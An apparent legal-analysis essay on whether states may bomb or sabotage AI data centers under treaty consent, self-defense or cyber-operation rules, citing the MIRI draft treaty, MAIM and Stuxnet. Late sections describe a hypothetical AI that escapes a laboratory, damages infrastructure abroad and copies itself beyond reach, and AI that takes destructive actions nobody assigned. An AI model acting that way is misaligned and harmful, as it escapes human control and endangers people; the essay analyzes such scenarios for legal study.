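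The two sides disagree partly because it is unclear what kind of consent a treaty clause contains. According to *The Notion of Consent in Part One of the Draft Articles on State Responsibility* (2014), the International Law Commission held for over three decades that consent to an act differs from the consent that makes an agreement binding. Permission for an act can usually be withdrawn, like permission for a neighbor to cross one's garden, while an agreement is more like selling the neighbor a right of way. A clause that permits future strikes has features of both, so each side can use the comparison that supports its position.

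The Democratic Republic of the Congo allowed Ugandan troops in and later told them to leave. In a 2005 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Congo needed no particular formality to withdraw its consent. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a state can end informal consent informally but must end treaty consent by the treaty's own procedure. The inference is reasonable, but the court did not have to decide how treaty consent ends, because it traced Uganda's permission to an informal arrangement that predated the two countries' security protocol.

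If Indonesia's objection does end its consent, the original obligation immediately applies to the United States again. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles, consent excuses an act only while the consent lasts. The American pilots would have to turn back, even if their government had relied on the treaty when it ordered them to take off.

Indonesia might still face consequences for its objection. A party can have the power to stop a strike but still break the treaty by using it, much as an employer can dismiss a worker in breach of contract and then owe damages. The other parties could respond with sanctions or with countermeasures, which may not involve force. On this reading, which seems the most cautious one for a government planning a raid, the MIRI draft would expose a state to penalties for refusing a strike but would not give anyone the right to ignore the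 refusal.

Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that would reduce the need for force. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would let either country shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that the chips worked only with continuing approval from several countries. Parties could keep important hardware in a third country, which could confiscate it. A state would have to consent to these measures in advance too, but they would not require an air raid, so they would be less likely to face the objection that no treaty can set aside the ban on force.

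### A host state that withdraws

Leaving the treaty is the more orderly way to end consent. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Negotiators who wanted lasting consent to strikes might therefore be tempted to leave the clause out.

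Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers whether parties should be able to withdraw from an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. Since he thinks one might, he recommends letting a party leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He expects governments to want a way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other fields. Without an exit, they might break the agreement.

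Finke derives the four-month notice period from construction times. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could be free of the cap by the time the outsider's data center was ready. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice.

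The notice period also determines how long advance consent lasts. If Indonesia gave notice of withdrawal on January 1, 2030, then on Buchan and Tsagourias's view its consent to strikes would last until the end of 2030 under the MIRI draft, but only until the end of April under Finke's proposal. A long notice period gives other states more time to act with some legal justification, but it also gives a government that fears a strike a reason not to join. If an objection alone ends consent, as others think, the notice period matters much less.

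Finke describes an unusual rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If a party is in an armed conflict when its 12-month withdrawal notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in an AI treaty might stop a state from escaping its obligations during a crisis. It could also trap an attacked state in the treaty, because the attack would prolong the consent that the attackers relied on.

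The MIRI draft declares Indonesia subject to Protective Actions even after it withdraws. Some treaties do continue to bind states that leave. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for another 10 or 20 years, but the MIRI draft's provision has no end date. Permanent consent would also be hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that parties may withdraw in exercising their national sovereignty. The draft calls the departed state a non-party, and Scher and colleagues explain that such a state gives up its right to AI infrastructure "in the eyes of all parties". That wording describes the remaining parties' view and is weak evidence that the departed state has consented to anything. The safer reading is that after withdrawal only self-defense or the Security Council could justify a strike.

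States may also disagree about whether a withdrawal took effect, as they still do about North Korea's exit from the NPT. Finke leaves contested withdrawals aside. Such a dispute would be much more dangerous under a treaty that permitted strikes, because the lawfulness of a raid could depend on whether the state was still a party. A milder dispute followed ECOWAS's threat against Niger, which it never carried out. In January 2024 Niger's military government announced that it was leaving at once, but ECOWAS insisted on the one-year notice period in its treaty, so for a year the two sides disagreed about whether Niger was still a member.

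### A host state that never signed

India's case is the simplest. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing, so India's silence while others negotiated would not count as acceptance. The MIRI draft would reserve large AI clusters for its parties. India would have no obligation to follow that rule, and only other governments would consider the Indian data center noncompliant.

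The same principle can complicate a strike on a treaty party. Brazil's consent would not let American bombers cross the airspace of a neighbor that had stayed out of the treaty. The International Law Commission notes that when an act needs the consent of several states, one state's consent does not excuse the act toward the others.

A treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if it also becomes customary law. If nearly every state respected a limit on training runs for years and regarded it as obligatory, India might eventually be bound by it, unless it had objected consistently from the start. Even then, India's duty not to build the cluster would not give other states a right to bomb it.

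The coalition might therefore try to get India to join the treaty, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. In its commentary on consent, the Commission cites the Nuremberg tribunal on Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The tribunal found that Austria had not consented, and that any consent would have been coerced and would not have excused the annexation.

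If the United States and China threatened to bomb a data center in India unless India signed the treaty, India's signature might not count as consent. The International Court of Justice held in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. If the United States and China had no right to bomb India, their threat would void the signature and the consent it gave. If they did have that right, the signature could be valid, but they would not have needed it for that strike. Coercing a country into signing therefore helps a coalition least when it has no other legal basis for a strike.

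Pressure without force does not void a treaty. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention in 1969, some states wanted economic and political pressure to void treaties too, but the conference condemned such coercion only in a separate declaration. Scher and colleagues would attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and they accept economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. Finke also expects the signatories to press other states to join. If India joined because sanctions left it little choice, it could not later escape the treaty on that ground.

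The MIRI draft is a difficult case because it combines both kinds of pressure. A party may keep a large cluster under supervision, but a non-party with the same cluster could face military action. India might argue that it signed to protect its data center from bombing, not to escape sanctions. Its case would be strong if an American official had explicitly threatened it shortly before it signed, and weaker if it had negotiated for years and won concessions before joining. Signatures would be more reliable if the coalition recruited members without military threats.

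A successful claim under Article 52 would do less damage to the treaty than one under Article 53, because it would release India while leaving the other members bound to one another. But India could reject the whole treaty, including its limits on training runs, because the Vienna Convention does not let the other parties keep a coerced state bound by the harmless clauses.

### The promise not to treat a strike as aggression

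Parties to the MIRI draft promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. This promise can bind Brazil, as a party, in its own dealings with the United States. Brazil could give up in advance its right to seek compensation, impose sanctions or protest diplomatically, provided that it did so without coercion and the strike met the treaty's conditions. The promise would be useful even if the strike turned out to be unlawful, because it would reduce the chance of retaliation.

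Brazil cannot waive other states' objections. The International Law Commission quotes a 1970 judgment in which the International Court held that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and gave the outlawing of aggression as one example. If the strike on Brazil breached such an obligation, India could object even though it was not bombed and Brazil had promised not to object. The parties' agreed description of the strike also would not bind the Security Council or a court.

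Article 103 of the UN Charter might even require a party to break its promise. Suppose Australia, another party, had carried out the strike, and the Security Council then ordered all UN members to impose sanctions on it. Brazil would have promised in the MIRI draft not to impose them, but its duty to carry out the Council's decision would prevail. The United States and China could veto such sanctions against themselves.

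If India were struck, the promise would restrain only states that might otherwise defend it. China could agree not to come to India's defense, because a state may choose not to use its right to help defend another. India would keep all its rights, whatever the parties called the operation. It could demand compensation and, if the strike amounted to an armed attack, ask other non-parties for military help.

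### What would settle the dispute over advance consent

A judgment of the International Court of Justice would be the most authoritative answer. The court would need a case where a state had used force under a treaty over the host state's objection, and both states would have to accept its jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly could get an answer sooner by asking the court for an advisory opinion on clauses such as Article 4(h). The opinion would not be binding, but governments would find it hard to ignore.

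Practice has so far been too ambiguous to settle the matter. The AU's Peace and Security Council once threatened Burundi with intervention under Article 4(h) if it refused a peacekeeping force, but the AU backed down when Burundi refused. Those who think consent must exist at the time of the intervention see this as support. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that states doubted whether the situation was grave enough and whether force was the last resort, and that very few criticized the threat on legal grounds. When ECOWAS forces entered the Gambia in 2017, the newly elected president had asked for help, so the operation did not depend on treaty consent alone. A clearer precedent would be an intervention that the host government opposed, the organization justified solely by the treaty, and other states accepted as lawful.

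Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* considers whether practice could change the rule that the African Union needs the Security Council's authorization to intervene. Practice has already changed the UN Charter's voting rules, since a permanent member's abstention no longer blocks a decision, although the text suggests that it should. But because the ban on force is peremptory, consistent practice would not be enough by itself, and the article concludes that it is "not at all certain" that the law has changed.

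Lawyers are trying to clarify the existing rules in the meantime. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee that includes de Wet, found it uncontested that consent can be a valid basis for military operations, but noted that its scope and the effects of withdrawing it raise important questions. The committee, whose mandate ran until 2026, included consent in treaties in its study. It was listed for a closed session at the association's Vienna conference that August (*The Conference*), and the association plans to publish a full conference report in 2027. The committee's conclusions will not bind any state, but negotiators of an AI treaty could use them to decide whether a clause on strikes is worth the risk to the rest of the agreement.

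## Whether building superintelligence can trigger self-defense

A government that wanted to bomb a data center in a state outside the treaty, without the Security Council's approval, would have to claim self-defense. The MIRI draft cites this right, and Hendrycks and Khoja invoked it for MAIM. The claim depends on whether one state's work on superintelligence can amount to an armed attack on another, or be evidence that one is coming.

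A claim of self-defense must pass several tests, which *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) discusses in order. First, there must be an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice defines as a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. A state must usually be responsible for it, although lawyers disagree about attacks by armed groups. The attack must have begun or, on a common but disputed view, be imminent. If these tests are met, lawyers then ask whether force is necessary to stop the attack and whether the response is proportionate. Because those last two tests concern the response, a government that proves it had no alternative to bombing must still prove that it faced an armed attack.

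The United States has a lower threshold for an armed attack, because it counts every unlawful use of force as one. But training a model is not a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that states do not regard even planting attack software in another country's networks as a use of force if it does no harm. Training a model on one's own territory is a much smaller step. The International Court of Justice also held in 1986 that only a state's own commitments, such as treaties, limit how heavily it may arm itself. Any claim of self-defense must therefore concern an attack that might follow the training.

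### How close the attack must be

On the strictest reading of Article 51, the words "if an armed attack occurs" mean that a state must wait until the attack has started, though not until the first explosion. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Roscini cites, allows "interceptive" self-defense against an attack that has begun but not yet had its effects, which would cover missiles already in flight.

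Other lawyers argue that because Article 51 calls the right of self-defense "inherent", the Charter kept an older customary right to act against an imminent attack, known as anticipatory self-defense. The classic statement of this right comes from the *Caroline* incident of December 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and set fire to an American steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

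The Caroline incident is a weaker precedent for anticipatory action than its fame suggests. The rebels already held an island on the Canadian side, so Britain was responding to fighting that had begun, and no general ban on force existed at the time. Roscini considers it unsettled whether customary international law allows anticipatory self-defense today. If it does, he would require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

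Under a looser reading of imminence, a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" to prevent an attack, even if the attack itself is some way off. D'Alessandra calls this contextual rather than temporal imminence. Similar ideas spread through counterterrorism policy. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) traces terms such as "elongated" imminence to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and describes them as attempts to reshape the law on force. The last-window test has some appeal against terrorists, who may surface only once before a bombing. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argued in June 2025 that the test is not the law and should not become law.

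All of these readings apply only when someone is going to attack. Preventive force instead means destroying a capability because a rival might one day misuse it. Roscini finds no basis for this in Article 51 or in general state practice.

### The case for acting earlier

The best argument for preventive force is that waiting can make self-defense pointless. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, point out that once nuclear missiles are in the air, there may be nothing left to defend. Superintelligence might leave even less time. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that it could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival's last chance to protect itself might come before anyone had decided to attack.

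Roscini's account of imminence gives this argument some support. He treats imminence as evidence of necessity, not as a separate requirement, because the closer an attack is, the less likely anything but force will stop it. If that is the rule's purpose, a state that could show in some other way that only force, used now, would work could reasonably object to being told to wait. It could add that the Security Council is no help when the rival holds a veto.

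But Roscini treats an armed attack as a separate condition that necessity cannot replace. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2005, when it rejected Uganda's claim to have acted in self-defense in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It said that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits.

Preventive self-defense also raises practical objections. A state acting preventively judges its own case from a forecast, which may be wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, required the danger to be "immediate and certain", not merely assumed. If the law allowed preventive force, both sides in a race would have the right to use it, and third states could no longer rely on the law to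 decide which one to help.

In 2022, Grimal and Pollard offered an unusual answer to the problem of forecasting. They proposed that a military AI should be able to authorize "pre-emptive" self-defense against a grave threat that is not imminent, which makes the force preventive rather than pre-emptive. In their example, a system detects in 2021 a threat that may not materialize until 2029. Force in 2021 would hardly ever be a last resort, so they would let the system assess necessity as of 2029, because they think it could work through every possible move in between, like a chess engine. The threat would have to be unlawful in itself and present a "clear and present danger". The system could choose only military targets and would have to consider civilian harm and the cost of rebuilding.

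Most of the proposal concerns influence operations, meaning propaganda that might lead people in the rival state to turn on their government. Grimal and Pollard raise the question of direct force only briefly and do not settle it. They concede that current law does not permit what they want. They test the existing rules on an invented island state that faces cyberattacks and a military build-up by a hostile nuclear power, and conclude that the island could not lawfully strike first.

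Unlike MAIM and the MIRI draft, which treat AI as the danger, their scheme uses AI to judge whether a danger exists. A government could still borrow the reasoning and claim that its models had predicted an attack by a rival's superintelligence. Roscini doubts that necessity and proportionality could be translated into computer code, because they depend so much on context. Other governments would also have trouble checking the prediction. Grimal and Pollard expect people to come to trust such systems without knowing how they reach their conclusions, but a state that reports a bombing to the Security Council has to give reasons.

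### What states have done and how others reacted

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense because Iraq intended to make nuclear bombs to use against it. It also argued that it had to strike before the reactor started running, since a later raid could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The self-defense claim was weak because any Iraqi nuclear attack was still years away, even if Israel would soon lose the chance to strike without that risk. A self-defense claim for striking an unfinished training run would have the same weakness.

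Twelve days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. Britain's ambassador, echoing Webster, said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Unlike the resolution, her explanation left room for a preventive strike after diplomacy had failed.

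Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards system. A state that bombed a data center under international inspection could expect a similar complaint. Governments protested much less when Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Their limited protest is poor evidence that the law had changed, because Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018 and so gave other states no legal claim to accept or reject.

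In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the United States openly tried to widen the right of self-defense. It said it must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies seeking weapons of mass destruction, and would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It called this pre-emption, but a danger with no known time or place is not imminent in Webster's sense, so much of what the strategy described was preventive force.

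When the United States invaded Iraq six months later, its letter to the Security Council relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions rather than on this doctrine. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, advised his government that international law recognized no right to pre-empt attacks that were not imminent. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted anticipatory self-defense but rejected preventive force by individual states, arguing that "Allowing one to so act is to allow all". It advised states that feared a more distant threat to take their evidence to the Council.

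The June 2025 strikes on Iran were the most prominent test of the last-window argument. According to D'Alessandra, both Israel and the United States appeared to argue that they had one last chance to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Israel also said it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, so it needed no new justification. Experts disagreed about whether the facts supported a claim of imminence, even in the looser sense.

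Governments also disagreed. Russia, China and many Arab and Muslim states condemned the Israeli attack, while the Group of Seven affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without giving a legal justification for the strikes. President Macron of France said that destroying Iran's nuclear sites might be legitimate but that the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council had condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, but it did not condemn these strikes. A future attacker could cite that difference, but Macron's remark illustrates that a government can sympathize with a strike without accepting a new rule that permits it.

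The argument was harder to repeat for the larger campaign of 2026. In a March 10 letter to the Security Council, the US government claimed to be defending itself and Israel. It described Iran's conduct as "ongoing attacks" within a long pattern of aggression, and said the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict. D'Alessandra rejects this on the facts, because the two had not been actively fighting just before the campaign. President Trump had also warned of Iranian missiles that could soon reach America, but his director of national intelligence testified that Iran could begin to develop such missiles before 2035 if it chose to.

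Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States had to strike first. He later retracted this. D'Alessandra quotes international lawyer Eliav Lieblich, who argues that a state cannot claim self-defense against the response to an attack it is helping to bring about. A state that can influence the first attacker must use that influence to stop the attack. The same argument would apply to an ally that joined a raid on a data center because it feared retaliation for the raid.

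Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as an important factor in assessing the June 2025 operation. They found the 2026 campaign harder to justify, partly because ceasefires had ended most of the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. D'Alessandra concludes that nobody has produced evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* goes further and argues that the United States deliberately and repeatedly treats the ban on force as optional.

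Shany and Cohen's second point is a problem for plans to strike data centers. Bombing a cluster mostly delays AI development, so the attacker would probably have to strike again. Each successful strike would weaken the legal case for the next one by pushing the danger further into the future.

Iran is also an easier case for self-defense than a rival that is only training an AI. Iran's leaders had long called for Israel's destruction, it backed armed groups that fought Israel, and the two countries had exchanged direct fire in 2024. The rival may have done none of this.

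### A training run meant for domination

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes in January that a training run in Texas will produce superintelligence in July. The American government controls the project, and leaked documents show that the government plans to use the system immediately to disable China's nuclear forces.

The planned operation could well be an armed attack. Buchan reports that a growing number of states would treat a cyber operation as force, even without physical damage, if its effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack, and crippling a country's missiles would be among the most serious cyber operations possible. If "domination" meant only that American companies would take over world markets, it would not be an armed attack. Few states count economic harm as force, and Buchan thinks those few are wrong. Building better weapons to bargain from strength would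 not be an attack either, although an explicit threat to use them might be unlawful.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for China. On the strict reading of Article 51, it must wait until the American operation begins. A strike in January would also fail Webster's test, since six months leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Even the last-window reading would not clearly allow it, because January is not the last opportunity if bombing the site in June would work just as well. On that reading, China could strike earlier only if something was about to close the window, such as a move to a bunker or an early version of the model that was already dangerous.

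China might still be able to stop the attack after its last chance to stop the training has passed. After July, it could still disperse its missiles, disconnect its command systems or threaten to retaliate. July would be the last chance to stop the attack only if superintelligence would make all of these measures useless, and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Wildeford and Delaney about whether it would.

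This example depends heavily on the leaked documents. Without them, China would have to predict that the run would succeed, that the model would be strong enough to overcome China's defenses, that Washington would decide to use it against China, and that it would do so by force. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of an attack would be about 41%. A government would find that risk terrifying, but Roscini requires the attack to be "unavoidable," and 41% is well short of that.

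China would next have to show that force was necessary. Roscini explains that a state need not try peaceful options that it could reasonably expect to fail. An American veto would make a request for Security Council action look hopeless. But China would have six months to publish its evidence, demand inspections, organize sanctions, or offer to halt its own projects in return.

Whether a response is proportionate depends on what it is compared with. Some lawyers compare it with the attack. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had used disproportionate force in 1988, when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels after a mine had damaged one American warship and killed nobody. China could not make that comparison in January, because it would have suffered no harm. Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the response with what is needed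 to stop the attack. On that view a single raid on the Texas site might be proportionate, but a campaign against every large American data center would be much harder to defend. China also could not lawfully strike to punish the United States or to deter other developers, which is a difficulty for MAIM because it is a strategy of deterrence.

China might reply that its survival was at stake, and cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these findings, which passed on the president's casting vote.

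The passage concerns how far a state may go when it is already acting in self-defense, so Roscini reads it as a point about proportionality. The Court also tied a state's right to survival to self-defense "in accordance with Article 51", so a threat to survival does not remove the need for an armed attack. If it did, the American government could make the same argument once China had launched missiles at Texas.

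### A training run that would end in an accident

Now suppose that a private company runs the Texas project and that neither it nor the American government means any harm. Chinese scientists expect the company to lose control of the system, which would then kill people around the world. This is much closer to the danger that Yudkowsky and the MIRI draft describe.

If a company builds the superintelligence, it is less clear who would be attacking. A company's conduct does not normally count as the state's unless the state directs or controls it. The American government might still breach a duty by knowingly letting an American company endanger other countries. That breach could entitle those countries to compensation or countermeasures, but failing to regulate a company is not an armed attack.

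Even if the government did run the project, an accident might not count as a use of force. Most commentators think a state must intend to use force to breach Article 2(4), and many say it must intend to use force against the particular state that was hit. They cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. China protested strongly but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force.

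Buchan, who with Tsagourias defended advance consent to strikes, disagrees with the majority. He notes that China called the bombing an attack and held NATO responsible "whether deliberate or not". He also reviewed recent official statements about cyber operations and found none that makes intention a condition. Australia and New Zealand, for example, consider the effects a state intended or could reasonably have expected.

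Buchan would require causation instead of intention. This means that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen it. For example, a state whose surveillance drone crashes abroad is responsible for the damage if the crash was caused by a storm that forecasters had predicted, but not if it was caused by freak weather.

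Buchan applies this to AI that acquires abilities nobody gave it, such as a program sent to copy another state's data that decides by itself to delete the data or shut down networks. He argues that states should not deploy such systems unless they are reasonably confident of how they will behave, and that a state that deploys one without that confidence should be responsible for the results. By the same reasoning, a government that ignored repeated warnings from its own researchers could hardly call a loss of control unforeseeable. If the system then destroyed power grids abroad, Buchan's test would support treating the damage as a use of force by that government.

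However, this extends his argument beyond the cases he discusses, in which states deploy systems against or inside other countries. A system that escapes from a laboratory is different, although the test of foreseeable harm could apply to it. His test would also work poorly if several countries lost control of equally destructive systems at once, because the harm would have happened without any one of them.

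Buchan writes about the ban on force, but Article 51 allows self-defense only against an armed attack. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) reads the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment as making scale and effects decisive, whatever the intentions behind the operation. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would easily be large enough. But in its 2003 judgment on the clashes between the United States and Iran, the Court asked whether mines and a missile had been aimed specifically at American ships, which suggests that intention still matters. The Court has never had to decide whether a pure accident can be an armed attack.

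Even if building superintelligence can trigger self-defense, a Chinese strike on an American data center would still come too early. Buchan's test assigns responsibility for harm that has already happened, and a foreseeable accident is not necessarily imminent. Necessity would also be harder to show, because the American government would not want the disaster either, and China could instead share its evidence, propose joint tests or ask for a delay. China would have a better case if Washington had seen the evidence and dismissed it, but it would still be using force against a danger rather than an attack. A state in that position might invoke the separate plea of necessity, which excuses some breaches of international law when a state faces grave peril.

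China's claim to self-defense would be far stronger than the one in January if a system had escaped and was doing serious damage abroad from servers in Texas, because the harm would already be under way. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and China could argue that a hostile AI should be treated the same way. Many states reject that doctrine, and an AI is not obviously comparable to an armed group. Roscini adds that force against such a group may target the host state's infrastructure only if the group is using it, a condition the servers would meet. Bombing them might still achieve little if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

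### Defending another state

In collective self-defense, the helping state needs a request from the victim state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice also expected the victim to declare that it had been attacked. Grimal and Pollard note that some commentators doubt the need for a declaration, but consider the request undeniably required.

If Japan believed that a North Korean training run threatened it, the United States could not lawfully bomb the site on Japan's behalf unless Japan asked. Even with a request, Japan would have to be facing an armed attack, and an American strike would have to be necessary to stop it. A training run would not become an armed attack because several countries feared it.

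To claim self-defense, a government would have to show that it was facing an attack or that a state facing one had asked for its help. Supporters of strikes often say that superintelligence threatens everyone, but international law has no procedure by which humanity can ask for help, and a state cannot appoint itself humanity's defender. The MIRI draft's statement that superintelligence anywhere threatens all parties is best read as an attempt to give each party its own claim, though the statement cannot bind a non-party.

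### What would settle the question

The International Court of Justice could clarify much of the law here by ruling on anticipatory self-defense, in a judgment or an advisory opinion. It declined to do so in 1986 and 2005 because the states involved had not relied on that doctrine. If the Court held that Article 51 requires an attack to have begun, a strike on an unfinished training run could not be self-defense. If it accepted the last-window reading, it would still have to decide whether a state can face an imminent attack from a rival that has not decided to attack, or from an AI that does not yet exist.

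Governments could also answer some of these questions by stating whether they think developing an AI, or losing control of one, can ever amount to an armed attack. Buchan has already used their published positions on cyber operations as evidence on intention and foreseeable harm. In *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (2026), Future of Citizenship asked how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Government statements would be more useful before a crisis than after a strike, when allies of both sides would have reasons to slant their interpretation of the law.

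States might instead write a wider definition of "armed attack" into a treaty, as American officials suggested for atomic weapons in 1946. This definition would face the limits that apply to any treaty clause on force, and it would not solve the problem of evidence. In the Texas example, China's case depends on what the model will be able to do in July and what Washington will do with it. Inspectors might be able to establish some of the model's future capabilities before the run finished, but probably not how Washington would use them.

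## Whether cyber sabotage and threats avoid the ban on force

A state that could stop a dangerous training run without using force would not need treaty consent, a claim of self-defense or the Security Council's approval. MAIM depends heavily on this possibility because Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on hacking, covert sabotage and the threat of both. Some of this conduct falls outside the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but it may still break other rules. Article 2(4) also bans threats of force, so threats need separate treatment.

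### Scale and effects

The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". A cyber operation can therefore be a use of force, but lawyers have had to work out how much harm it must do to qualify.

The most influential answer comes from the *Tallinn Manual*. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 caught NATO's lawyers unprepared, and in 2009 NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn asked a group of experts to work out how existing law applied. They published a first manual in 2013 and an expanded one, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017, neither of which is binding on states.

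Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, explains the test in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. The experts took the International Court's "scale and effects" test for an armed attack and applied it to the lower threshold of force. In their view, a cyber operation is force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be force. When an operation breaks nothing and hurts nobody, they would weigh factors including how severe and immediate the harm is, how directly it follows from the operation, how deep the intrusion goes, whether armed forces are involved, and what the target is.

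The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organizations that have since published views on how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work that collects these views, states increasingly agree that a cyber operation counts as force if it causes, or is likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. The United States, for example, considers whether the damage resembles that of a bomb or missile.

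States disagree about whether cyber operations that cause no physical damage can count as force. France does not rule it out. Norway would consider counting severe disruption of a power grid or banking system, and the Netherlands leaves open whether very serious financial harm could be enough. Italy says it is controversial whether loss of function alone qualifies. Brazil urges caution, and noted in 2021 that no state was known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force.

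### What Stuxnet did and how lawyers classed it

The closest precedent for sabotaging a data center is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz mainly between June 2009 and May 2010. A 2012 New York Times article, reprinted in a casebook by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that the last attacks in the series temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges.

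The extent of the physical damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (Roscini, 2014) notes that Iran stopped feeding uranium into many centrifuges during this period, but that faults in the machines might explain it. Iranian officials did not confirm any physical damage, according to *Stuxnet*, an analysis by CCDCOE, the NATO center that commissioned the manual.

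Most lawyers who have examined Stuxnet class it as force, assuming it broke centrifuges. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the manual's experts all agreed on this but were divided over whether the damage was severe enough for an armed attack. Roscini agrees that it was force if it caused the damage, but doubts that it was an armed attack. David Fidler, an American law professor writing in 2011, thought one could plausibly argue that it was force, an armed attack and an act of aggression. James Lewis, a security analyst in Washington, told the same newspaper that a cyberattack would generally not be an act of force and that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice".

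Fidler also noted how little governments had protested. He took this to suggest that they did not think Stuxnet had triggered the rules on force, perhaps because the leading cyber powers wanted room to use such tools. Roscini replies that Iran did protest, calling the attack "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter's principles. He adds that other governments had non-legal reasons to keep quiet. They lacked reliable information, some were glad to see Iran's program delayed, and some may have wanted to run similar operations. No state had admitted responsibility or offered a legal justification that others could accept or reject. A state that sabotaged a data center might also meet little protest, but it could not treat that as permission.

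### Slowing, corrupting and destroying

Suppose that the United States hacks a privately owned data center in China where a company is training a large model.

In the mildest case, the operation delays the training run by a month and leaves the equipment intact. States that look for physical damage would not call this force. France would also consider who carried out the operation, how far it penetrated and what it targeted, but delaying a commercial model is much less serious than paralyzing a power grid. France's answer could change if the Chinese military owned the project, because France lists penetrating military systems to compromise French defenses as a possible use of force.

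Corrupting the model's files is more serious. Roscini distinguishes attacks on systems that store information from attacks on systems that run machinery, and only the second kind directly causes physical damage. The developer might lose a few days' work if it has a clean backup, but could lose everything it spent on the run if it doesn't. Even that loss would probably fall short of the national economic harm the Netherlands has in mind. But if hospitals or power companies already relied on the model, people might be hurt, and Australia would count such indirect harm if the attacker could have foreseen it. Sabotaging a model before release is therefore less likely to be force than sabotaging one in use. Merely copying the files is espionage, which Roscini thinks can never be force if it damages and disrupts nothing.

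A cyber operation that physically destroys chips resembles Stuxnet and would almost certainly be force if the damage were extensive. Destroying 10,000 Nvidia H100s, at 2025 prices of about $30,000 each, would cost the owner some $300 million. It is less clear whether destroying a few dozen chips would be force, because some lawyers think very slight damage falls below the threshold.

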